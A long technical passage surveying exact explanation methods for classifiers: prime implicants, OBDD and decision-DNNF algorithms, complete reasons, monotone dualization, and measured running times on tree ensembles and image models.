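The finished diagram for the loan rule has ten decision nodes, which is no improvement on listing the three terms. The method helps when there are many prime implicants with a regular structure. The majority vote of 21 features has 352,716 prime implicants, each with 11 features, but a diagram can represent them all with 252 decision nodes because the nodes only have to record how many features a term has included and left out so far. A SAT-based loop would need a blocking clause for every term.

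The number of recursive calls also has to stay small. Each call makes three more, one for each half and one for their AND, so 60 variables could lead to 3⁶⁰ calls. As with Apply, the program stores each result and reuses it if the same function comes up again. For example, the formula (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₃₀ ∨ y₃₀) has 2³⁰ prime implicants, one for each way of picking a variable from every clause, but the recursion reaches only about 60 different functions, and the result has 150 nodes.

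The program can run out of memory even if the final set of prime implicants is small. When the recursion leaves out several variables in a row, it has to form the AND of f over all their possible values. For ten variables, that means combining 1,024 versions of f. The diagram for this AND can be much larger than the diagram for f.

A user can count the prime implicants in one pass over the finished diagram, without listing them, but a plain count is too high. The sign of an absent variable can be true or false, so each prime implicant of the loan rule corresponds to two assignments, and the count is six instead of three. Requiring the sign to be false whenever the variable is absent fixes this. Counting only the assignments in which a given feature occurs then gives the number of prime implicants that contain it.

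### Filtering the set by constraints

Some prime implicants are of no use because they describe only inputs that cannot occur or that the user doesn't care about. According to Liem and Dubslaff, earlier programs went through all the prime implicants one by one and discarded the unwanted ones, which limited them to small problems. Their own algorithms apply the constraint directly to the diagram of prime implicants. The user supplies a second OBDD for a set C of inputs and chooses one of three filters:

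- The *existential* filter keeps a term if at least one input in C fits it.
- The *universal* filter keeps a term if every input in C fits it.
- The *subset* filter keeps a term if every input that fits it is in C.

On the loan rule, the filters give these results for two choices of C:

| C | Existential | Universal | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | xy, yz | xy, yz | none |
| 011, 110, 111 | xy, ¬xz, yz | none | xy, yz |

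If C contains a single approved applicant, the existential filter returns that applicant's sufficient reasons.

The existential filter goes down both diagrams together, one feature at a time. If the term contains x, the filter continues with the inputs in C that have x = 1, and if the term contains ¬x, with those that have x = 0. If the term leaves x out, the filter tries both halves and keeps the term if it passes in at least one. The subset filter is similar, but when x is absent it requires the term to pass in both halves.

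Liem and Dubslaff illustrate this with an email program that has six features: the basic mail function m, signing s, encryption e, and the encryption methods Caesar (c), AES (a) and RSA (r). A valid configuration includes m. It has exactly one of the three methods if it includes e, and none otherwise. Eight of the 64 possible configurations are valid. Deciphering is slow with AES or RSA, and the user wants to know what makes it slow.

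The algorithm first treats the 56 invalid configurations as if they had the effect, so that they cannot rule out a short explanation. The resulting function has five prime implicants: ¬m, ¬ec, e¬c, a and r. The existential filter removes ¬m and ¬ec, which fit only invalid configurations, since every valid program has the mail function and none has the Caesar method without encryption. A further step keeps only the most general causes. It keeps e¬c (encryption without Caesar), which fits all four slow configurations, and removes a and r, which fit two each.

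The same approach works for classifiers with impossible inputs, such as a person who is over 30 but not over 5. The filters avoid listing the terms, but they start from the complete diagram of prime implicants, so they don't help if that diagram doesn't fit in memory. Liem and Dubslaff have released their programs, which use the OBDD library BuDDy, but they leave measurements to future work, so it is not yet clear how much larger the problems can be.

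### Lists built from the leaves upward

A decision-DNNF has AND nodes as well as decision nodes. de Colnet and Marquis extend the recursion to these circuits and prove that it lists all prime implicants in output-polynomial time. Their version keeps explicit lists of terms instead of a diagram. It visits each node once, after the nodes below it:

1. A literal has itself as its only prime implicant. "True" has the empty term, and "false" has none.
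2. At an AND node, the branches share no variables, so the prime implicants are all the combinations of one prime implicant from each branch.
3. At a decision node, the program applies the Coudert–Madre recursion to the lists of the two branches.

Suppose the bank also requires an identity document, either a passport (p) or a national card (q). The circuit is then an AND node that joins the loan rule to p ∨ q. The loan rule has three prime implicants and p ∨ q has two, so the combined rule has six: xyp, xyq, ¬xzp, ¬xzq, yzp and yzq.

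At a decision node, the program also needs the prime implicants of f₀ ∧ f₁, which it computes from the lists for f₀ and f₁. It joins every term on one list with every term on the other, discards contradictory results, and keeps only the joined terms that contain no other joined term. For the loan rule, this means joining y with z.

The proof that this takes output-polynomial time relies on the fact that no node's list is longer than the final list. At a decision node, each prime implicant u of f₁ gives a distinct prime implicant of f, which is u itself if u also implies f₀ and x ∧ u otherwise. The list for f is therefore at least as long as the list for f₁, and the same holds for f₀. At an AND node, the combined list is at least as long as each input list.

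The inequality can fail for an AND of functions that share variables. A majority vote of 21 features has 352,716 prime implicants, and a unanimous vote has one. Their AND is the unanimous vote, so a program that first listed the prime implicants of both functions would waste nearly all its work. This is why the method needs a decision-DNNF and cannot run on an ordinary formula.

Output-polynomial time can still be long. For the majority vote of 21, the list for the "true" branch of the root has 184,756 terms and the list for the "false" branch has 167,960. Joining every pair would produce 31 billion terms to find the 167,960 that leave out the variable at the root. A program can avoid this by first checking whether one branch implies the other, as the "false" branch does here. When neither branch implies the other, joining the pairs still takes most of the time, and an OBDD of occurrence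 and sign variables may be a better choice.

### Finding a term that is missing from the list

The bottom-up construction outputs nothing until it reaches the top node. For users who want only a few prime implicants, de Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm that takes a partial list and either finds another prime implicant or determines that the list is complete. Calling it repeatedly lists all the prime implicants in incremental polynomial time.

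The algorithm assumes that the list is complete and works from the top node downward to find a contradiction. At each node it derives the lists that the two branches should have and checks those first. A contradiction can take three forms:

- The list for a node is empty, but some input makes the node true.
- Both branches of an AND node have complete lists, but some combination of their terms is missing from the node's own list.
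- Both branches of a decision node have complete lists, but a prime implicant of f₀ ∧ f₁ is missing.

For example, the algorithm might receive the loan rule and the incomplete list xy, ¬xz, on which the simple SAT loop could stop. Removing x from xy gives y, the complete list for the "true" branch. Removing ¬x from ¬xz gives z, the complete list for the "false" branch. Together, the two branches require the term yz, which is not on the list, so the algorithm returns yz.

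If the list contains only xy, the algorithm finds the contradiction lower in the circuit. No term on the list contributes to the "false" branch, yet that branch is true when z is true. The algorithm takes z, a prime implicant of that branch, and extends it on the way back up. At a decision node, it adds the literal for the branch it came from unless the term already implies the other branch. Since z does not imply y, the result is ¬xz. At an AND node, it adds any prime implicant of the other branch.

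Different paths can lead to the same node, so the algorithm might have to check that node many times. To avoid repeating the check, it records how many prime implicants a node has once it has found them all. On later visits, it only compares this number with the length of the new list. Every term on the new list is a prime implicant of the node, so the list is complete if the numbers match.

Each search reads the whole list found so far, so searches slow down as the list grows. For all 352,716 prime implicants of the majority vote, reading the lists alone would take about 62 billion steps. The search is therefore best for finding a few terms, each guaranteed to be new, while the bottom-up construction is better for the complete list. The paper proves the bounds on both algorithms but reports no running times.

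### One reason for one input

For a single decision, one sufficient reason is easy to find, because the deletion loop needs only one pass over the circuit per feature.

De Colnet and Marquis also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one "abductive explanation" from a decision tree or an OBDD. This can look like a contradiction because many researchers use that name for sufficient reasons, but the theorem is about an older meaning from research on reasoning with incomplete knowledge. In that research, the function describes background knowledge, and certain variables are allowed as hypotheses. An abductive explanation of an observation is a term over those variables that is consistent with the knowledge and, together with it, implies the observation.

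In the paper's example, the knowledge describes which creatures exist in Tolkien's Middle-earth, the hypotheses are physical attributes, and the observation is that a creature serves in the armies of evil. Pointy ears and non-human skin together explain the observation, because only orcs have both among the creatures described.

This problem is hard because it restricts which variables may appear but leaves their values open. To prove that it is hard, de Colnet and Marquis take any CNF and add one switch variable for each clause. Their classifier finds the first switch that is off and outputs whether the corresponding clause is true. If all switches are on, it outputs "yes". A small decision tree can compute this classifier. An implicant without switch variables must make every clause true, so one exists exactly when the CNF is satisfiable.

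A sufficient reason takes its feature values from the input. For example, a bank may want to know whether its decision on an applicant follows from only the features the applicant can change. It fixes those features at the applicant's values and runs one test. It faces the hard problem only if it asks whether *some* values of those features would guarantee a loan.

### The complete reason

All the sufficient reasons for a decision fit into one formula, the *complete reason*. We can derive it from the implicant test for decision-DNNFs, which finds the nodes that a term forces to be true. Now consider only terms made of the input's own literals, and leave open which of these the term contains. Let R be the condition under which the term forces a node:

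1. For a literal that agrees with the input, R is the literal itself. For one that disagrees, R is false.
2. For an AND node, R is the AND of the conditions for its branches.
3. For a decision node on x, let A be the condition for the branch that the input selects, B the condition for the other branch, and ℓ the input's literal on x. Then R = A ∧ (ℓ ∨ B).

Rule 3 says that the term must always force the selected branch. It must also force the other branch unless it fixes x.

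The applicant x = y = z = 1 selects the "true" branch, where the condition is y. The condition for the other branch is z. The complete reason is therefore

y ∧ (x ∨ z)

and its prime implicants are xy and yz, the applicant's two sufficient reasons. For the applicant 110, the literal z disagrees with the input, so the formula becomes y ∧ (x ∨ false), which is xy. For 011, it is z ∧ (¬x ∨ y), with the sufficient reasons ¬xz and yz.

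For a refusal, the same rules apply to the circuit for ¬f. For the applicant 000, the result is ¬z ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

Computing the complete reason takes one pass, and the result is about as large as the circuit if the program shares repeated parts as the circuit does. For the majority vote of 21 with every feature true, a graph with 121 decision nodes thus yields a compact description of 352,716 sufficient reasons. The complete reason contains no negations apart from those in the input's own literals, so making more of these literals true can never make it false. This makes some questions easy to answer, such as whether every sufficient reason contains the high income, y. We set y to false and all the other literals to true. The formula y ∧ (x ∨ z) becomes false, so every sufficient reason contains y.

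For a decision tree, the complete reason can also be written as a short CNF, with one clause for each path to the opposite answer. A hitting-set program starts from the same sets as these clauses, which here are y and x ∨ z. In an OBDD, paths can share nodes, so the CNF can be exponentially longer than the diagram, as it is for the majority vote.

### Why all the reasons are harder to list

De Colnet and Marquis show that the bottom-up construction also lists the sufficient reasons for one input if it discards every term that disagrees with the input. However, its time bound no longer holds, because a branch can have more sufficient reasons than the node above it.

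An extreme case is a committee of 21 members in which ordinary proposals need a majority, but a proposal to change the statutes (x) needs a unanimous vote. If all 21 members vote for a change to the statutes, the only sufficient reason for its approval is the set of all 21 votes. This set doesn't include x, because a unanimous vote is enough for any proposal. To find this one reason, a bottom-up program would list all 352,716 sufficient reasons in the branch for ordinary proposals.

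The symbolic recursion avoids this detour. It needs sufficient reasons only for the selected branch and f₀ ∧ f₁, both of which are the unanimous vote here. It also needs only the occurrence variables, because the input determines the signs. But the diagrams for f₀ ∧ f₁ can still grow too large at later steps, so there is no general guarantee.

An output-polynomial algorithm for this task would also solve *monotone dualization*, a problem that has been open for decades. Monotone dualization asks for all minimal hitting sets of a family of sets, in time polynomial in the combined size of the family and the list of hitting sets. It becomes a problem about explanations when the elements are yes/no features and a classifier rejects exactly one input for each set and accepts all others. In the rejected input, the features in the set are false and the rest are true.

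For the sets {y} and {x, z}, the classifier rejects the inputs 101 and 010. A reason for accepting 111 consists of features fixed to true and must rule out both rejected inputs. It therefore has to contain y to rule out 101, and x or z to rule out 010. In general, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the family. With m sets and n features, a decision tree with at most mn decision nodes can represent the classifier, and so can a small OBDD.

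For decision trees, listing sufficient reasons also reduces to monotone dualization, because the complete reason of a tree is a short CNF and the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of its clauses. The sufficient reasons of a decision tree can therefore be listed in output-polynomial time if and only if monotone dualization can be done in output-polynomial time. For OBDDs, the reduction proves only that listing sufficient reasons is at least as hard as monotone dualization.

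### Is monotone dualization still open?

As of late 2026, it is still unknown whether the problem has an output-polynomial algorithm, although there is new evidence that it doesn't. In 1996, Fredman and Khachiyan published two algorithms for checking whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete, and the faster one is still the fastest known method. It takes N^O(log N / log log N) steps, where N is the combined size of the family and the list. The exponent grows slowly but without limit. Ignoring the constant, it is about 4.6 for N = 10⁶ and 7.5 for N = 10¹².

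In October 2026, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, showed that no output-polynomial algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. This hypothesis states that solving 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses with at most three literals, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Their proof turns a 3SAT formula into a family of sets and a partial list of its minimal hitting sets:

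1. Divide the variables into k blocks, and create one element for every way of setting the variables in a block.
2. Create one set for each block, containing all its elements, and one set for each clause, containing the elements that make the clause true. Choosing one element per block amounts to choosing an assignment, and the choice hits every set exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.
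3. A hitting set could also contain two elements from the same block, which do not describe an assignment. To deal with these cases, replace every set by many larger ones, chosen so that any hitting set with two elements from one block contains a hitting set with fewer than k elements.
4. List all the minimal hitting sets that fall below a certain size, which is less than k. Any minimal hitting set missing from this list has exactly k elements and describes a satisfying assignment.

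The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the list is incomplete. The family and the list have a total size of 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), so checking the list for completeness in polynomial time would solve 3SAT in time of the same form, which would contradict ETH.

The paper is dated October 12, 2026. Two weeks later, the first of two refutations of ETH appeared. Algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The theorem of Kobayashi and colleagues is still correct, but it assumes ETH, which is false.

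Their reduction also works under an assumption weaker than ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. An output-polynomial algorithm for dualization would refute it, since n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3) grows more slowly than n^0.7. So under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, neither dualization nor listing all sufficient reasons for a decision tree is possible in output-polynomial time.

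Other results from 2026 need no assumption, but they apply only to particular algorithms. Elbassioni (2026) proves in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* that both 1996 algorithms take more than polynomial time on some families of inputs, however they choose the variable to split on. The same holds for Berge multiplication, which adds the sets one at a time and updates the list of minimal hitting sets after each, because on some families the intermediate lists become too long whatever order the sets are added in.

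These results do little to predict the time needed for a typical decision tree. Elbassioni notes that several implementations of the 1996 algorithms run much faster than the theoretical limits. The refutations of ETH also do not speed up the SAT calls in earlier sections. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), subexponential algorithms of this type overtake the best earlier ones on general 3SAT formulas only at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

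## How far the methods reach on trained models

Worst-case bounds give little idea of how long a particular trained model will take to explain, so users need measurements. Published measurements cover the time to find one sufficient reason for a decision and the time to list all of them. Finding one reason for a decision by a random forest of 100 trees usually takes less than a second, but listing every reason can require hours of compilation even for a forest of 25 trees.

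### Single trees and linear models

Finding one sufficient reason for a decision tree is routine. The deletion loop makes one pass over the tree for each feature, so a tree with 1,000 leaves and 50 features takes about 100,000 steps. Listing all the reasons calls for the hitting-set tools compared earlier.

Linear models are just as fast. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, timed the search for one prime implicant in linear classifiers whose features lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there is only one rival class, and the predicted class leads it by

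−1 + 3a + 2b − c

For an input with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the lead is 2.8. Freeing a feature can lower the lead by up to 2.7 for a (at a = 0), 1.6 for b (at b = 0) and 0.5 for c (at c = 1). Freeing both b and c still leaves a lead of at least 0.7, so a alone is a sufficient reason.

With one rival, freeing features in order of how much this reduces the lead, smallest first, gives a shortest reason. With several rivals, freeing a feature can reduce one lead slightly and another a lot, so no fixed order is always best. Hoarau and colleagues compared three rules on Digits, a dataset with 64 features and ten classes. Freeing features in their original order kept 37.6 on average and took 0.29 milliseconds. Starting with the features that least reduce the total lead over all rivals kept 30.1 and took 0.37 milliseconds. The third rule frees whichever feature leaves the narrowest remaining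 lead as wide as possible. It kept 29.7 features but took 4.9 milliseconds.

### One reason for a random forest

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their SAT encoding on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. For each dataset they trained a forest of 100 trees with a depth between 3 and 8. They then computed one sufficient reason for each of 8,746 decisions on a laptop. The average time per decision was under a second on all but three datasets.

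The slowest runs occurred on datasets with many classes. Runs on karhunen, which has 64 features and ten classes, took 2.78 seconds on average and 14.6 seconds at worst. Runs on letter averaged only 1.61 seconds, although it has 26 classes and its forest had 44,304 nodes.

The deletion loop keeps a feature whenever the solver finds a counterexample, so the number of satisfiable calls equals the length of the reason. On the karhunen dataset, about 35 of the 64 calls were satisfiable, so a typical reason contained about 35 features. On ionosphere, it contained 22 of 34. The solver is fast enough for these forests, but few readers could use a reason that long.

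Izza and Marques-Silva also timed Anchor, a popular program that looks for short rules by sampling and offers no guarantee. The SAT method was faster on 8,438 of the 8,746 decisions, and Anchor's average time was 14 times as long.

In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), another group timed the SAT-based method of the PyXAI tool on random forests. The table compares its sufficient reasons with PyXAI's "direct" explanations, which simply collect the conditions on every path that the input follows through the forest. All the numbers are averages:

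| Dataset | Conditions on the paths | Conditions in the sufficient reason | Seconds per sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 107.5 | 18.8 | 0.81 |
| autism | 62.4 | 11.2 | 0.11 |
| breast | 65.4 | 23.3 | 0.08 |
| cars | 21.0 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| census | 241.6 | 10.8 | 15.70 |
| compas | 146.6 | 33.2 | 1.45 |
| credit australia | 139.1 | 38.3 | 0.12 |

The sufficient reasons leave out between 64% and 96% of the conditions on the paths. Most of the reasons are still long, so they apply to few other inputs. On the adult dataset, the average reason covered 3% of the data. Anchor's rules covered 36% with about three conditions each, and 99% of the inputs they covered got the same prediction.

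That percentage, the *precision*, should be 100% for a sufficient reason, but the study measured 99% for PyXAI on adult and cars. The difference could come from an encoding error, such as the mishandled ties that PyXAI's developers later corrected, or from a different way of measuring precision.

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the trees in a forest grow in number and depth. Two of the three helped develop those methods. The paper instead proposes explaining rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure.

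### One reason for boosted trees

To test a candidate reason for a boosted-tree model, the program fixes the candidate's features. For each rival class, it uses a MaxSAT solver to find the largest possible value of the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If this maximum is negative for every rival, the candidate guarantees the prediction.

The main measurements come from a 2022 version of this method, which Izza and colleagues later extended to forests with weighted votes. The tests covered 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. Each model had 50 trees per class with a depth of at most 3 or 4, and the program computed one reason for each of up to 200 decisions per dataset. Here are the times on a laptop:

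| Method | Average time per decision | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSAT | 3.2 seconds | 42 seconds |
| SMT solver | 16.7 seconds | 1,482 seconds |
| Anchor | 10.2 seconds | 508 seconds |

The MaxSAT and SMT programs returned the same reasons, but MaxSAT was faster, even though its formulas were much larger, with up to 102,611 clauses against 5,771 constraints for SMT. Both programs used the plain deletion loop because QuickXplain had not helped in early tests. Listing all the reasons took the SMT program too long to be practical.

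Izza and colleagues describe several techniques that speed up the MaxSAT calls:

- **Stopping early.** The solver doesn't need the exact maximum. One assignment in which the rival wins or ties shows that the candidate fails, and an upper bound below zero shows that it holds.
- **Reusing cores.** The formula stays the same from one call to the next, and only the fixed features change. The solver stores the unsatisfiable cores it finds and uses them again when they still apply.
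- **Grouping similar weights.** MaxSAT solvers often deal with the largest weights first. The usual ways of grouping weights fail here because almost every leaf has a different weight, so the program groups those that are close together. For example, it splits 0.72452, 0.72284, 0.41645, 0.41527 and 0.16249 into the first two, the next two and the last.
- **Trying recent winners first.** When the program looks for a change that flips the decision, the same two or three rivals tend to win repeatedly. It therefore checks the rivals that have won recently before the others.

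The same work uses the encoding of random forests to check fairness. The formula contains two copies of the forest and requires their predictions to differ on inputs that match in everything except protected features such as sex. A satisfying assignment is a pair of people whom the forest treats differently only because of those features. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such pair exists. One solver call therefore covers all possible inputs, whereas a sufficient reason explains a single decision.

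### Compiling a forest with a sorting network

Compilation started with small models, such as the Bayesian classifier for House votes. Ji and Darwiche compile random forests, where the main obstacle is encoding the vote among the trees. A CNF for this vote is either far too large or needs auxiliary variables, so they use a circuit that is not a CNF.

They build it from a *sorting network*, which sorts a fixed number of values through a fixed series of comparisons. Each *comparator* takes two values and outputs the larger first. For true-or-false values, the larger is their OR and the smaller is their AND. The network sorts the trees' votes with the "yes" votes first, so the k-th output is true exactly when at least k trees vote "yes".

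The heart-disease forest has three trees with the votes t₁, t₂ and t₃. The number of inputs must be a power of two, so a fourth input is always false. The network then works as follows:

1. Compare t₁ with t₂, which gives t₁ ∨ t₂ and t₁ ∧ t₂. Compare t₃ with false, which gives t₃ and false.
2. Compare the larger values of the two pairs, which gives t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ t₃ and (t₁ ∨ t₂) ∧ t₃. Compare the smaller values, which gives t₁ ∧ t₂ and false.
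3. Compare the two middle values, (t₁ ∨ t₂) ∧ t₃ and t₁ ∧ t₂. The larger is the network's second output:

((t₁ ∨ t₂) ∧ t₃) ∨ (t₁ ∧ t₂)

This formula is true when at least two trees vote "yes". Replacing each vote with its tree's formula, such as p ∧ r for t₁, gives a circuit over the patient's features alone. For 100 trees, the network has 128 inputs and 1,471 comparators, which add fewer than 3,000 gates to the trees' formulas.

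With more than two classes, whether a class wins also depends on how the other votes are split. Four votes out of ten win if the other two classes have three each, but lose if one of them has five. Ji and Darwiche therefore build one network for each rival of a class. Its inputs indicate which trees vote for the class and which trees do not vote for the rival. As in the SAT encoding, a single count compares the two classes. With n trees, the network's n-th output is true exactly when the class has at least as many votes as the rival. An AND of the results for all rivals gives the circuit for the class.

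Ji and Darwiche built these circuits for forests of 15 to 100 trees with a depth of at most 4, on 19 datasets. The slowest case, a 100-tree forest for the five-class ecoli dataset, took 7.11 seconds and produced circuits with 83,106 nodes in total. An earlier method that compiles the whole forest into one decision diagram needed 3,297 seconds and 1.1 million nodes for a forest of the same size. The earlier times come from another publication and different hardware, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the machines. The diagrams were smaller than the circuits on only four simple datasets. Ji and Darwiche also tried 1,000 trees, where the longest run took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes.

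### All the reasons for a forest's decisions

These plain circuits don't allow quick implicant tests because the branches of an AND can share variables. In the formula above, both t₃ and t₁ ∨ t₂ depend on the patient's circulation. To get a tractable form, Ji and Darwiche replace every gate of the network with a call to their version of Apply. The result for each class is an AND of decision graphs, one for each rival class, and one pass over these graphs gives the complete reason for a decision. Adding a plain gate takes constant time, but a call to Apply can produce a graph much larger than its inputs.

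For some datasets they had to use smaller forests, with as few as nine trees. They then listed all the sufficient reasons for up to 100 test inputs per dataset. The table shows nine of the 19 datasets, with averages in the last four columns:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Seconds to compile one class | Reasons per decision | Seconds to list them | Fewest feature changes that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
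| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 1.1 | 2.75 | 0.0001 | 1.16 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| phoneme | 5 | 64 | 287.9 | 2.88 | 0.0004 | 1.42 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 2,056.3 | 6.44 | 0.01 | 1.88 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,227.6 | 3.50 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,154.9 | 40.33 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 73.8 | 122.36 | 3.06 | 1.66 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 511.9 | 132.04 | 7.38 | 1.21 |
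| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 454.7 | 761.00 | 77.25 | 1.73 |

The compilation times are for a single class. The wine forest has three classes, so compiling it took about 2.6 hours, although it has only 25 trees and 403 nodes. Twelve of the 19 forests had at least 50 trees.

After compilation, listing all the reasons took less than 0.04 seconds per decision on 13 datasets and less than a second on 15. The other four were wine, twonorm, ring and ionosphere. Listing time appears to depend more on the number of features than on compilation time. Ionosphere has the most features, 34, and had by far the most reasons. The ann-thyroid forest took 37 minutes per class to compile, but its decisions had only three or four reasons each.

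Compilation is worth the time for a user who needs complete lists of reasons, since a partial list can be misleading about which features matter. Compiling both classes of the appendicitis forest took about 69 minutes. Izza and Marques-Silva's solver took 0.03 seconds to find one reason on their own 100-tree forest for this dataset, so it could have found about 137,000 single reasons in the same time, for a dataset of only 106 patients.

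### How easily a forest's decisions flip

The last column of the table is the *robustness* of a decision, Ji and Darwiche's term for the smallest number of features whose change can flip it. They compute it in one pass over the complete reason. Each literal counts as 1. An AND takes the lowest count among its branches, since making one branch false is enough to make it false. An OR adds the counts, since every branch has to become false. For the loan applicant with x = y = z = 1, the complete reason y ∧ (x ∨ z) gives min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, because losing the high income is enough to flip the decision. The addition is correct only if the branches of the OR share no features, which Ji and Darwiche's construction guarantees.

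The average number of features changed was below two on all 19 datasets. On iris, banknote and ecoli it was 1.00, so changing a single feature was enough for practically every decision explained. This count ignores the size of the change, so moving a petal length from one end of its range to the other counts the same as moving it just past a threshold.

When a feature has more than two values, whether changing it flips the decision can also depend on the new value. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if at least one of two features lies in the lower two of its three ranges, and both features start in the lowest. Moving both to the middle range changes nothing, while moving both to the highest flips the decision. The complete reason records only the input's own values, so it doesn't distinguish between these changes. Ji and Darwiche therefore also compute a *general reason*, which keeps the whole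 set of values that would preserve the decision. On 17 of the 19 datasets, fewer than ten minimal conditions per decision were enough, on average, to describe every shortest way to flip it.

### From pixels to neurons

Neural networks are much harder to explain exactly. The encodings of binarized networks quickly become very large, and programs for real-valued networks, such as VeriX+ and FAME, guarantee the prediction only for small changes to the pixels outside the explanation.

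Two papers from 2026 look for prime implicants inside the network instead, at a layer close to the output. Hoarau and colleagues apply their method for linear models to the last layer. They trained an image classifier to distinguish cats, dogs and birds. Its convolutional layers turn a picture into 512 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each *neuron* of the second-to-last layer, and the linear last layer computes the three class scores from them. A prime implicant here is a minimal set of neurons whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other neurons take.

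| Rule for removing neurons | Neurons kept, out of 512 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 434.4 | 5.0 |
| Lowest total cost first | 372.0 | 6.2 |
| Keep the narrowest lead as wide as possible | 353.8 | 331.0 |

The search is fast, but even the shortest of these reasons contain more than two thirds of the neurons. Hoarau and colleagues note that several neurons often represent the same thing. The test also covers every combination of neuron values, including ones that no picture can produce, so some of the neurons it keeps may be unnecessary for real images.

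The guarantee requires the layer after the neurons to be linear, as the last layer is in most classifiers. It also requires the neurons to have a bounded range, which they usually don't, because a ReLU neuron can output any positive number. Hoarau and colleagues bounded the range by using a sigmoid function, which keeps the output between 0 and 1, in the last convolutional layer. For an ordinary network, one could estimate the bounds from sample images, but the guarantee would then be only statistical.

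A heatmap presents the result by tracing the selected neurons back to the image and colouring the pixels that influenced them most. The guarantee does not extend to this heatmap, because changing only the uncoloured pixels can change the values of the selected neurons, and the prediction can change too.

### Reasons made of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use words instead of neurons. In their results, "harbour" can be a sufficient reason for classifying an image as a ship, and "forest" for classifying one as a deer. They explain three kinds of classifier, built on the image models ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP. CLIP places images and text in the same space of vectors, so it can also supply a vector for each word. The method works as follows:

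1. Choose a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, and use CLIP to turn captions about each concept into a vector.
2. Take the vector that the classifier computes for an image just before its final layers, and translate it into CLIP's space with a linear map learned from training images.
3. *Erase* a set of concepts by changing the vector until these concepts have no strength in it.
4. Translate the vector back, run the final layers, and check whether the prediction is still the same.

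A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. Checking every combination for a set of two concepts out of 300 would take 2²⁹⁸ runs. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the final layers are *monotonic*, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. Under this assumption, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough.

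The loan rule shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. If erasing a feature sets it to false, keeping only the guarantor turns the applicant x = y = z = 1 into 001, whom the bank approves, so the one-run test would accept the guarantor alone as a reason. But the guarantor alone isn't sufficient, because restoring the job gives 101, whom the bank refuses. The true sufficient reasons are xy and yz. Experiments by Canizales and colleagues support the assumption for their classifiers but don't prove it, so their reasons have a weaker guarantee than those from a solver.

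The explanations also depend on the vocabulary, the linear map and the way of erasing concepts. Canizales and colleagues tried three erasure methods. One, SpLiCE, first rebuilds the vector from a small number of concepts. For VGG19 this rebuilding often changed the prediction before any concepts were erased, so they dropped SpLiCE for those models. With another, LEACE, the search found no sufficient reasons in the main experiments, partly because each erasure took so long to compute.

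The number of concept-based reasons can be very large. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture, a hitting-set search limited to 250 rounds found an average of 195 sufficient reasons per image. Testing the reasons found for each image on the others raised the average to 10,234. Even these lists may be incomplete because the search was limited.

Far fewer reasons are enough for a group of images with the same prediction. In each of the four groups in the main experiments, five or fewer reasons applied to all the images with at least one erasure method. Reasons with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

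Some of the common reasons make little sense. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, "coal" and "fairy" were each among the five most widely applicable reasons. The classifier may rely on an irrelevant pattern, but the linear map or the concept vectors could also be the cause. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the linear map may be the cause for VGG19, whose reasons included the most irrelevant concepts.

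None of these studies explains a language model in use. CLIP can process text, but here it served as an image classifier. Hoarau and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. Canizales and colleagues plan to apply their method to language models, which produce a sequence of words instead of choosing among a few classes, and expect that the explanations will have to account for the order of the generated text.

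## Checking an explanation and reading it correctly

Most wrong explanations look as plausible as correct ones, and a user who receives only the finished term can't tell them apart. "Coal" as a reason for recognising farmland is an exception because it is easy to distrust. A correct explanation can also mislead a reader who mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about the world.

### One proof and one counterexample per literal

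To confirm that a term is a prime implicant, one needs a proof that it forces the answer and, for each literal, an example in which the term fails without that literal. For the loan rule and the term yz, the check has three steps:

1. Give a solver the encoding T, the negated answer ¬o and the literals y and z. It must report that they are unsatisfiable together.
2. Drop y and look for a refused applicant who fits z. Applicant 101 has a job and a guarantor but no high income, and the bank refuses.
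3. Drop z and look for a refused applicant who fits y. Applicant 010 has a high income but neither a job nor a guarantor, and the bank refuses.

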